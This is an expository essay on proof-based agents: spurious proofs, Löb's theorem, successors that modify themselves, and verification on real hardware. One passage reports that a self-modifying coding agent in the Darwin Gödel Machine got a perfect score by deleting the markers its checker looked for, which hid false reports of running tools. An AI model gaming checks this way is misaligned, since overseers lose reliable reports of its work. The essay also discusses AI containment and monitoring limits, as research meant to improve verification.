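Demski and Garrabrant show what this does to an agent that chooses by proof. The agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Two short programs describe the situation, and each can refer to the other's code. The universe U returns 5 if the agent A returns 5, and 10 if A returns 10. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form

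(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

One would expect the agent to find only x = 5 and y = 10, and to take the $10. But if it searches for long enough, it takes the $5. To see why, let P be the statement

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because its condition, "A = 10", is false, and an if-then statement with a false condition is always true. So if P has a proof, P is true.

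This argument uses only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry it out too, and can therefore prove □P → P. The argument only assumed that P has a proof, but Löb's theorem now implies that such a proof exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

This "spurious proof", as Demski and Garrabrant call it, is valid. Every step follows the rules of the logic, so a proof checker would accept it. Its conclusion is also true, because the agent does take the $5.

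The agent's mistake is to treat "A = 10 → U = 0" as a statement of what would happen if it took the $10. The conditional rules out only the case in which the agent takes the $10 and the universe returns something other than 0. That case never occurs, because the agent never takes the $10. "A = 10 → U = 10" and "A = 10 → U = 1,000,000" are true for the same reason.

More thinking doesn't correct the error, because the agent's choice keeps the conditional true. A robot that chooses its actions using proofs could avoid the faster of two aisles forever because it had proved "if I take that aisle, I crash", which stays true as long as the robot never takes the aisle.

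### Agents that stop searching

A real agent has to stop searching eventually, for instance after checking every proof of up to k characters. Löb's original theorem doesn't quite cover this case. If P's shortest proof were longer than k characters, the agent would miss it and take the $10, which would make P false. The system therefore can't use the argument above to prove □P → P.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) adapts Löb's theorem to proof searches of limited length. Let □ₖ mean "has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement that depends on k. In the simplest form of the bounded theorem, if the system can prove □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then for every k above some threshold, p(k) is true and has a proof of at most k characters.

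For the five-and-ten agent, p(k) is the statement P about an agent with search limit k. If P has a proof within the limit, the agent finds it, so the theorem applies. When k is above the theorem's threshold, the agent takes the $5.

More computing power therefore makes this agent worse. It takes the $10 by default when its search limit is too small for it to find a proof, but takes the $5 when the limit is large enough. A team might see only good choices when testing the agent on a slow computer, then install it on a faster one where it takes the $5.

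The same reasoning can also have good results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Critch's program FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof, within its search limit, that the opponent will cooperate. If the limit is large enough, two FairBots cooperate with each other, because a proof that they cooperate would make them do so. This is hard to see because each search seems to depend on the other succeeding first, which suggests that both will fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and none at first gave the right answer for a valid reason. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) had already established this kind of cooperation for unlimited searches.

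Nobody has worked out how large the limit must be for a standard proof system. Levine lists this as an open problem. While checking that problem in 2026, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof, and Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since proved a bounded version in Lean for one specific system, Peano arithmetic with added names for two actions. The result shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value, so an engineer can't use it to tell whether a particular search limit is large enough.

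It may also be hard to prove that an agent below the threshold takes the $10. The agent takes it only if its search fails, so a verifier has to prove that no suitable proof exists within the limit. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a proof of the search's failure always exists when the search fails, but that it may be longer than the limit. The agent may therefore be unable to predict its own default choice.

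### Changing the order of the search

The agent above is biased, because only a proof in favour of the $5 can change what it does. A fairer agent would accept the first proof it found about both bills and take whichever bill that proof favoured. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, since the ordinary proof is very short in a two-line universe. But Demski and Garrabrant note that trying short proofs first fails to protect the agent in a more complicated universe. The ordinary proof must include a derivation of what the universe does, so it gets longer as the universe becomes harder to predict, while the spurious proof doesn't need that derivation and hardly gets longer.

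*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses an idealised agent that can instantly tell whether any statement has a proof. For each action, the agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stops at the first one for which "if I take this action, I get this payoff" has a proof. It then takes the action with the highest payoff it found. The paper's theorem gives these results for the two bills when the agent breaks ties in favour of the $10.

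| First payoff tried for the $5 | First payoff tried for the $10 | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| Any | 5 or 10 | $10 |

In the second row, the agent takes the better bill because of a spurious proof that taking the $5 would give it nothing.

Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent is guaranteed the best result, whatever the true payoffs are, if and only if it tries the highest possible payoff first for every action. A spurious proof would then make an action look as attractive as possible instead of worthless, so it would no longer cause the agent to reject that action.

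### Acting against proofs about oneself

An older repair, from Vladimir Nesov, has a similar effect. Before considering any payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Benson-Tilsen calls this "playing chicken with the universe".

A sound system can't contain a proof of this kind, because the agent would make its conclusion false. The agent therefore never proves "I don't take the $10", and it can't use that statement to derive absurd conclusions about the $10.

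Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because it makes the agent deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. An agent able to rewrite its own code might delete the rule. It is also unclear how to extend the rule to agents that reason with probabilities.

The rule also makes verification harder. Suppose the robot's options include driving at full speed into an aisle where people are working, and the engineers want to prove that it never does so. No such proof can exist in the formal system that the robot searches, because the robot would find it and drive into the aisle. The engineers could use a stronger system that assumes the robot's system is sound. A simpler solution is to remove the dangerous option from the robot's list, so that the rule never applies to it.

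### Forced exploration

An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. To estimate the payoff of an action, it might calculate the probability of each payoff given that it takes the action. This means dividing by the probability that it takes the action, so if the agent is certain that it won't, the calculation becomes 0/0.

A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the answer may still not be sensible. Suppose the robot always turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It would then expect a right turn to end badly, because it turns right only when its circuits are damaged.

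*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a related failure in logical inductors. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements that no one has yet proved or disproved. It treats these probabilities as prices in a market where no efficient trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. A trader that bets an action would turn out badly can keep the agent from ever taking it. Because the agent doesn't take the action, nothing shows that the bet was wrong, so the trader loses no money and can make the same bet next time.

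One response is to make the agent try every action with some small probability, so that it learns from experience what each one does. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore in this way. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Even unpredictable exploration can lead an agent to the wrong conclusion when others react to its usual behaviour. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A single random theft might go unpunished, so the agent might conclude from exploring that stealing is worthwhile. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent whose policy was to steal.

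Exploration is dangerous when a machine can hurt people. A robot could learn what happens when it doesn't brake for a worker only by sometimes not braking. If it made ten decisions a second and explored on one in every thousand, it would explore about every 100 seconds.

### Counterfactuals from outside the logic

The remaining fix is to stop using if-then statements to represent what would happen. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) examines two ways to do this. The standard one is a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and a single node represents the agent's action. To evaluate an action, one removes the arrows leading into that node, sets the node to the action, and works out the effects. In the five-and-ten problem, setting the node to 10 gives the correct payoff of 10.

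The method requires someone to represent the action as a single node, although many transistors produce a real robot's action. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a model that leaves out the transistors could deal with an agent that may overheat, when some decisions take more computation than others. The warehouse robot has a similar problem, because its work warms its distance sensor.

Copies of the agent cause a different error. Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The causal method changes the agent's action while holding the copy's fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would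 each get if both cooperated.

The second approach would set the output of the shared program instead of the action of one machine. Both players' actions would then change together, and the agent would cooperate. But the graph would have to include every part of the world whose behaviour depends on the program, which might mean a copy written in another programming language or an opponent that imitates the agent 80 per cent of the time. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no general way to build such a graph. Proof-based agents were appealing partly because their search for proofs would find these connections automatically.

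*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes self-predicting agents that can take account of copies of themselves. But these agents still calculate probabilities given their own actions, so every action must have some chance of occurring.

### Verifying the agent from outside

An outside verifier doesn't need any of these repairs to solve the five-and-ten problem. It can replace the agent in the universe with a free variable a. The universe then becomes a function U(a), and the verifier can prove that U(a) = a whether a is 5 or 10. The statement "U(10) = 0" is false, so a sound system can't prove it. The agent's statement, "A = 10 → U = 0", was true only because A stood for a particular program that never returns 10.

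Demski and Garrabrant observe that someone who can try different agents in the same problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which is most of the task. Benson-Tilsen notes that his agent could also try different agents, by proving what would happen if any given program were put in its place. He didn't allow this because he wanted to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves.

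The braking robot's proof uses the outside view. Its model describes what happens after either command, so an engineer can prove that "carry on" leads to a crash even though the network never gives that command near an obstacle. However, the variable replaces the agent only where the engineer puts it, so if a second robot runs the same program, the model may treat that robot as an independent part of the environment. A safety proof that covers everything the second robot could do still holds, but a comparison between two actions may be as misleading as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

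A proof that an embedded agent produces about itself is therefore reliable for the action it takes, but not for the alternatives. If the robot proves "if I take the left aisle, I hit nobody" and then takes the left aisle, it will hit nobody, provided the proof system is sound and the model is right. But if its log also contains a proof of "if I take the right aisle, I hit a worker", that proof may not be evidence that the robot would have hit anyone there.

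This matters whenever a specification compares actions, as in "choose the option that injures the fewest people". A robot could injure one person after proving that its only alternative would injure two, even though the alternative would have injured nobody. A proof checker would accept the proof. To catch the mistake, a verifier would have to require a different theorem that treats the robot's action as a free variable and states what each option would cause.

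## Proving that a self-modified agent or a successor is safe

A robot that acts on its own proofs might also use them to decide whether to replace its program, or to build a second robot and hand over its work. The proof then has to cover everything the new program will do for as long as it runs. If the new program can replace itself, the proof has to cover those replacements too.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

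Rice's theorem, from 1953, establishes that no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has a given behavioural property, such as "never outputs a speed above 2 metres per second". The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends on what a program does and not on how its code is written.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of argument to self-modification. It concerns a "gate", a program that always either accepts or rejects a proposed update. In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The current agent scores 0, so the gate should accept exactly the updates that score 1. Suppose an update runs the gate on the update's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate must then either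 accept an update that is no better than the current agent or reject a real improvement.

Common changes to the gate don't help. A gate that flips coins and is right at least two-thirds of the time still fails, because an ordinary program could work through every sequence of flips and take the majority decision. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to write an update that defeats it, but such an update still exists. Repeatedly improving the gate doesn't help either. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that a program that revises itself any number of times before answering can't decide anything that a single fixed program couldn't.

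Alfonseca and colleagues use a similar argument against the containment of very capable AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). Suppose a containment program could always determine whether running a given program would harm people. For any harmless calculation, someone could write a program that runs the calculation and then does something harmful if it ever finishes. This program harms people exactly when the calculation finishes, so the containment program could determine whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment is impossible in principle.

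The mathematics is correct, but it rules out much less than that. A containment program doesn't have to classify every program, because it can reject any it can't verify is safe. For example, it could reject the program above unless given a proof that the calculation never finishes. Moser and colleagues note that a gate that rejects every update never accepts a bad one. Their theorem applies only to gates that must also accept every good update.

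An agent that builds a successor can follow Omohundro's advice to engineers by choosing a design it knows how to prove safe and writing the program and the proof together. The gate then only has to check the proof, which always takes a finite number of steps.

Moser and colleagues conclude that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. A proof that an update beats the current agent may have to show that the current agent never outputs 1, perhaps because it runs forever. A program could list every update that has a valid proof by going through all possible proofs in order, but no program can list every real improvement.

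The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues is stronger when a system comes without a safety proof and nobody can redesign it. Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a large language model with memory and access to tools, so a rule requiring one would exclude every such model, including the harmless ones. The rule would be safe, but companies that want to use the models may not accept it.

### The Löbian obstacle

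Proofs raise a different problem when the successor also acts on proofs. Suppose robot A acts only when it has proved in a theory T that the action is safe. It wants to switch on robot B, which follows the same rule but plans faster. Let S(b) mean "action b is safe", and let □ again mean "T has a proof of". Robot A knows that

if B does b, then □S(b).

To approve B, robot A has to prove that if B does b, then S(b). The missing step is

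□S(b) → S(b).

Let S(b) mean that action b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves S(b), then b is safe" only if it can already prove S(b). Robot A therefore can't approve B on the general ground that B reasons correctly, and has to prove that each action B might take is safe.

The obstacle remains even for actions that A knows are dangerous. If b is "drive into a worker", A can prove that b is unsafe, but it can't prove that B will never find a proof that b is safe. If A could prove that, it could also prove that T is consistent, which T can't prove about itself.

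Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the "Löbian obstacle" in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A property "tiles" if each agent passes it on to the next.

Checking B's every action in advance would solve the problem, but if A could do that, it would have little need for a faster planner. The alternative is for A to base its confidence in B on how B chooses, without predicting each action. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) call this "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that authors can't predict what characters smarter than themselves would do. A chess player can similarly be confident that a champion program will win without being able to predict its moves.

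### Trusting a weaker theory

A theory can prove the soundness of a weaker one. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ add the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every statement P. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. A robot that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, because T₅ includes the axioms "if T₄ proves P, then P", which T₄ lacks.

Each handover uses up one level. If the robot replaces itself every night, after five nights the current robot uses T₀ and can't approve a successor. Adding a theory above all the numbered ones doesn't remove the limit. A robot using that theory could choose a successor at any numbered level, such as T₁₀₀₀, but the levels would still run out from there.

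This limit may matter less than it seems for an ordinary machine. Engineers could start the warehouse robot at level one million, enough for more than 2,700 years of nightly replacements, and the facts it needs about aisles and brakes probably don't depend on the axioms that each generation gives up. The limit is a more serious problem for a theory of self-improvement, because every successor is weaker in one respect than the agent that built it. Starting from the same level, an agent that modified itself thousands of times a second would run out of levels within minutes.

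### Proof systems that trust their successors

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two constructions in which an endless line of agents can each approve the next, without their reasoning ever falling below a chosen strength. One of them, parametric polymorphism, uses an unspecified whole number κ. All the agents share a theory T that has an extra axiom for each statement φ about κ:

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

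Suppose each robot acts only if it can prove that there will be no collision for the next κ days. Today's robot can prove that there will be no collision today. The axiom also lets it conclude that tomorrow's robot, which follows the same rule, will be safe for κ − 1 days. Together these cover κ days, so today's robot can approve its successor without using up a level.

The axiom is safe to add. It requires nothing when κ is 0. If all the axioms are true when κ is 5, then everything T proves is true when κ is 5, which is what the new axiom requires when κ is 6. By induction, the axioms are true for every whole-number value of κ. A person outside the system can therefore read a proof of "no collision for κ days" as a guarantee for any number of days.

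The robot can't interpret its own proof this way. If T could prove that κ is greater than 0, it could also prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the robot can't rule out that its guarantee covers zero days.

The method also works better for avoiding harm than for getting things done. The statement "the shelf arrives within κ days" must hold even when κ is 0, so the robot has to deliver the shelf today and can't leave the job to tomorrow's robot, however reliable that robot is.

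Removing this restriction entirely would be dangerous. Fallenstein and Soares discuss the "procrastination paradox", in which an agent must eventually do something and trusts its successors completely. Each night, the robot reasons that tomorrow's robot will act only on a proof that the shelf will arrive, so it can leave the delivery until then. Every later robot reasons the same way, and the shelf never arrives.

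Weaver avoids the obstacle by weakening what the agent concludes. He adds the word "assertible" to the agent's theory, where a statement is assertible, roughly, if it has a perfect justification. The agent may infer from A that A is assertible, but it has no axiom for the reverse inference. The enlarged theory can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the agent hasn't shown that its theorems are true.

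Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" also permits it. A robot can now act on an assistant's report that it has found a proof, without checking the proof line by line. Or suppose the robot knows that for every number n it could prove "the schedule has no conflict on day n", but it can't prove that the schedule never has a conflict. The new rule still lets it take any action that "the schedule never has a conflict" would permit.

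A successor that acts alone is harder to prove safe, because the first agent has to approve all of the successor's future judgements at once. In Weaver's solution, the first agent must prove that success is "assertible" κ₁ times over, meaning it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. The second agent must do the same with κ₂ and the third with κ₃, where each number is one larger than the next. Adding one more "assertible" to the front of the second agent's guarantee gives exactly what the first agent needs.

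κ₁ can't be any particular number, because ordinary whole numbers can't keep decreasing forever. Weaver calls this reasoning "nonstandard", as he does the two earlier constructions, and suspects that any solution to the problem as stated will be nonstandard too. He also has to give up the rule that statements about assertibility are either true or false. His simplest suggestion is to let the second agent think but not act, which keeps the first agent in control but limits how fast the two can work.

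### Machine-checked reflection

*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements this kind of trust in HOL4, a working proof assistant that uses higher-order logic (HOL). Given a statement φ, the program produces a machine-checked proof of "if HOL proves φ, then φ".

Löb's theorem allows this because the proof assumes that a certain extremely large infinite set exists, which HOL can't prove. Fallenstein and Kumar use this assumption to construct a model of HOL inside HOL, meaning a collection of sets that satisfies HOL's axioms. Whatever HOL proves is true in that model. They then show that φ means the same thing inside the model as outside it, so φ is true.

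An agent that accepts the assumption can therefore trust a successor that reasons in plain HOL, though this is still one step weaker than the agent's own system. For longer sequences of successors, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of such sets and use a version of the κ method. Anyone relying on the result would have to accept claims about infinite sets that are unrelated to robots. However, the proof assistant checks every step of the argument, which earlier work had left to human readers.

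### Changing the logic of knowledge

Another approach changes the rules that Löb's theorem depends on. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* identifies four conditions that together imply the theorem in a logic of knowledge. The logic must allow self-referential sentences, and the agent must know every theorem of the logic. If the agent knows both A and "if A, then B", it must know B. If it knows something, it must also know that it knows it.

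The last condition, called positive introspection, is the easiest to question. People often know things without having considered whether they know them. The standard logics include or imply this condition, so the paper proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid Löb's theorem.

A logic of knowledge without positive introspection may describe a human-like reasoner better, but it doesn't help an agent that acts on formal proofs. If the agent's theory T has a proof of A, then T can also prove that the proof exists, by checking it. Positive introspection therefore holds for proofs in any theory strong enough to describe its own proof checker, and the designer can't remove it by choosing a different logic of knowledge. An agent could use such a logic only if "knowing" meant something other than having a proof in T, and its designers would then need another reason to believe what it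 knows.

### Trust in probabilities

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes estimating and minimising the probability of failure instead of requiring certainty. If each handover has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unsafe successor, ten years of nightly handovers have at most about a 0.4 per cent chance of producing one. If an agent never stopped modifying itself, the risk per handover would have to shrink over time for the total risk to stay low. For example, if the allowed risk halved at each handover, the total would never exceed twice the first risk. But the evidence for each new design would have to be twice as strong as the evidence for the last.

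Löb's theorem doesn't carry over directly to probabilities. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, is the best-developed probabilistic approach. A logical inductor can have well-behaved beliefs about its own future probabilities. Conditional on its later self giving a statement a probability above 90 per cent, its present probability for that statement approaches at least 90 per cent. For any computable limit on proof length that grows over time, it also becomes almost certain that no proof shorter than the limit derives a contradiction from its theory.

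These results hold only in the limit. They don't give a time after which the inductor's trust in its later self is justified, and its early beliefs can be almost anything. The later self is also the same algorithm after more computation, so a successor with a different design would need a separate argument.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) raises a similar possibility for the heuristic estimators that the Alignment Research Center studies. An estimator that trusted itself would raise its estimate on learning that a good argument for a high estimate exists, even if it hadn't seen the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't appear to prevent this, but investigating the idea properly requires a clearer picture of how such an estimator would work.

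### Agents with no reason to change themselves

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if, given the chance to modify the other agent, it would not prefer to do so. An agent's properties tile if the agent trusts its later selves in this sense.

Many agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying earns $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, an ordinary agent refuses to pay, because paying would only lose it $10. Before the flip, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

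Updateless decision theory removes this motive. It picks the response the agent would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, with a response for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its results depend only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, some other policy produces the same behaviour without it.

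They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes a single enormous choice and has no later decisions to trust. Their main theorem concerns an agent that chooses one response at a time. This agent knows what rule it will use to make later decisions but not what it will decide, so the theorem allows for successors whose actions the agent can't predict.

The theorem holds only under strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response and can't cause further modifications. The agent must also coordinate its choices. Suppose an agent chooses between a green button and a red one, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too, and would then have a reason to rewrite itself.

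The most demanding assumption is that the agent estimates the value of its future best choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing the move. They acknowledge that this almost defeats the purpose of not predicting the later agent.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens that assumption for an agent that learns. If the agent misjudges the value of its future choice by at most ε, self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most ε. Under further conditions, the average error over time approaches zero. This is an improvement, but an average is a weak guarantee when changes are permanent. An agent that made a serious mistake on nights 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would never stop making mistakes, yet its average error would approach zero. One mistaken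 rewrite could also remove its ability to learn from its other mistakes. The paper's method for reaching a globally best result requires exploration, which is dangerous for a robot working near people.

Tiling also preserves bad properties as readily as good ones. A robot that values only fast deliveries may see no reason to change this, and its successors will then have the same values. According to *Abram Demski*, a page by the research training programme MATS, Demski has since moved towards a model closer to what happens in AI companies. In this model, one logical inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and another represents the progress of AI. The question is when the first should trust the second.

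### Small errors in judgement

Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the option to self-modify does no harm to a perfectly rational agent that judges every future by its current goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that this option can harm an agent that sometimes picks an action slightly worse than the best one.

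In their model, the agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ per step. Suppose γ is 0.99, so that the most it can earn is worth 100, and suppose it tolerates errors worth up to 0.01. A modification that ruins everything from 917 steps onwards costs it less than 0.01 by its present reckoning, because 0.99 to the power of 917 is about 0.0001. The agent may therefore accept it. In general, the possible loss after t steps is

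ε/γᵗ⁻¹,

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). If each step is one night, this robot could go from a negligible error to total failure in about two and a half years.

Imperfect knowledge has a milder effect. If the agent always chooses the action it judges best, but its measure of value is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2 out of 100, and the loss doesn't grow with time. This is because such an agent never accepts a modification that it expects to make things worse.

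These are worst cases, and the model excludes any correction by people. It also treats self-modification as a special kind of action by an agent outside its environment. But Tětek and colleagues show why proving that an agent has good goals today isn't enough. A verifier would also have to bound how badly the agent chooses, and a constant bound may not be enough if the agent discounts the future.

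### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its measure of utility. While one part of the program acts in the world, another searches for proofs. The machine switches to new code when it proves that switching now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search, which might lead to a better rewrite later. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

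The guarantee holds only if the axioms about the environment are true. The Löbian obstacle also applies if the new code will make further rewrites based on its own proofs, because the machine then has to trust proofs it hasn't seen. Moser and colleagues show that a proof requirement of this type rules out infinitely many improvements.

The main practical problem is that useful proofs are too hard to find. A program built around a language model would have to prove that a new prompt or editing tool raises expected utility across all its future tasks. Nobody has a mathematical description of the tasks or the model that would make such a proof possible.

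### Testing changes instead of proving them

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the proof with a test. It starts with a coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that lets the model read and edit files. The system selects an agent from an archive and has it study records of its failures and change its own program. The modified agent then attempts tasks from a programming benchmark. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent. The language model stays the same.

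Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to generate several solutions and choose among them.

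In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a self-modifying agent defeated the test used to measure its progress. The underlying model's output sometimes included false reports of running tools. The researchers asked the system to fix this, and measured progress with a program that searched the agent's records for certain markers. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the program could no longer detect the false reports. The researchers noticed because they could trace the history of changes.

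A high benchmark score also didn't reliably show that an agent would produce good successors. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues call this the "metaproductivity–performance mismatch". Their system judges an agent by the benchmark scores of its descendants. It outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot while using less processor time. One of its agents, developed with GPT-5 mini then run with GPT-5, matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of tasks.

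The scores of an agent's descendants are better evidence of its potential than its own score alone, but they still come from a benchmark. Neither system's tests check whether an agent would delete a user's files, misuse a password or behave differently on tasks unlike those in the benchmark. A Gödel machine would have to account for such harms if its measure of utility included them. The empirical systems rely on isolated test environments and human supervision to limit such harms.

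### Better scores from worse agents

A gate can be right about what it measures if time and the number of proposals are limited. Moser and colleagues prove that a gate can run every proposal for a fixed time and reliably find one that improves the measured score, if one exists. The self-referential update can no longer do the opposite of what the gate decides, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself and would run out of time.

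However, the measured score can rise while the agent gets worse. In their construction, a program starts out able to solve every task, but too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes it fast at one more task and makes it fail at another. The results for ten tasks are as follows.

| Update | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
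| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, and each is an improvement by the gate's own measure. This can happen without any cheating. An occasional test with a much longer time limit would reveal the loss, but the agent could lose something else that the longer test doesn't measure.

Self-modification can also weaken the evidence from earlier tests. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers agents that change the range of patterns they can learn. If this range grows without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer determine how the agent behaves in new situations. Passing a test that was informative about the original robot might then be little evidence of how its tenth successor will behave.

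Developers can use proof for some requirements and testing for others. The Gödel machine is impractical largely because it requires a proof that each self-modification is beneficial. The warehouse could keep its nightly proof of the braking rule and use tests only to find out whether each new network delivers shelves faster. If the tests are misleading, deliveries become slower, but the network still follows the braking rule.

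This avoids the Löbian obstacle as long as the robot can't replace the proof checker or the rule. A person could decide on changes to those. The theorems of Moser and colleagues don't apply to a gate that consults a person, but they also don't guarantee that the person will decide correctly. An agent built around a language model could apply the same division only to the program around the model, since nobody can yet prove that the model follows such a rule.

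## Making the proof hold for the machine that runs

The nightly proof of the braking rule is about a mathematical function, but a program stops the robot. A compiler translates that program into machine instructions, and a chip warmed by the motors runs them using rounded numbers. The proof applies to the robot only if this machine computes the function closely enough and in time.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to apply. It includes the specification, the proof checker, and the layers of software and hardware on which the network runs. An embedded agent's processor sits in the same warehouse as the shelves, so the agent's surroundings or its own activity can change what it does by affecting any of those software and hardware layers. Nothing in the warehouse could affect them if the agent stood outside its environment.

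| Layer | What a proof usually assumes | One way the surroundings can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Sums are exact, or their rounding is known | Other users' requests change the order in which a shared server adds numbers |
| Compiler | The machine instructions do what the source code describes | An automatic update replaces the compiler before the nightly build |
| Operating system | Programs can't alter each other's memory, and data arrives intact | A busy program delays the network's next reading |
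| Chip | Each instruction does what the manual describes | Heavy use of one part of memory flips a bit in another |
| Physical conditions | Temperature and power stay within limits | The motors heat the processor until it slows down |

A failure in any of these layers counts towards P(not M), the chance that reality departs from the model. If each of the five had at most a one-in-100,000 chance of failing on a given day, even a perfect proof could guarantee only that the system's chance of failing that day was at most five in 100,000.

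### The order of addition

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. A computer that kept three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 would then leave 0. If it subtracted first, as in 1,000 − 1,000 + 4, it would get 4.

Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes to 0 in the common 64-bit format, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. A network's units add up their weighted inputs in an order that depends on the software library, the chip, and how many inputs the machine handles at once.

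Network verifiers also round numbers when they compute. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that many verifiers modelled floating-point arithmetic inaccurately. Given a trained network, their method efficiently found inputs for which a verifier's robustness result was wrong. They could also construct networks for which another type of verifier gave wrong results.

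More careful verifiers round each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so that their bounds always contain the exact output. Szász and colleagues point out that these bounds still describe an ideal network with exact arithmetic, and that the output of the deployed network can fall outside them. They prove that when the additions may happen in any order, a verifier that calculates intervals in one order can miss an output that another order produces. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't solve the problem, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. Repeating the verification in exact arithmetic wouldn't help either, because the deployed network doesn't use it.

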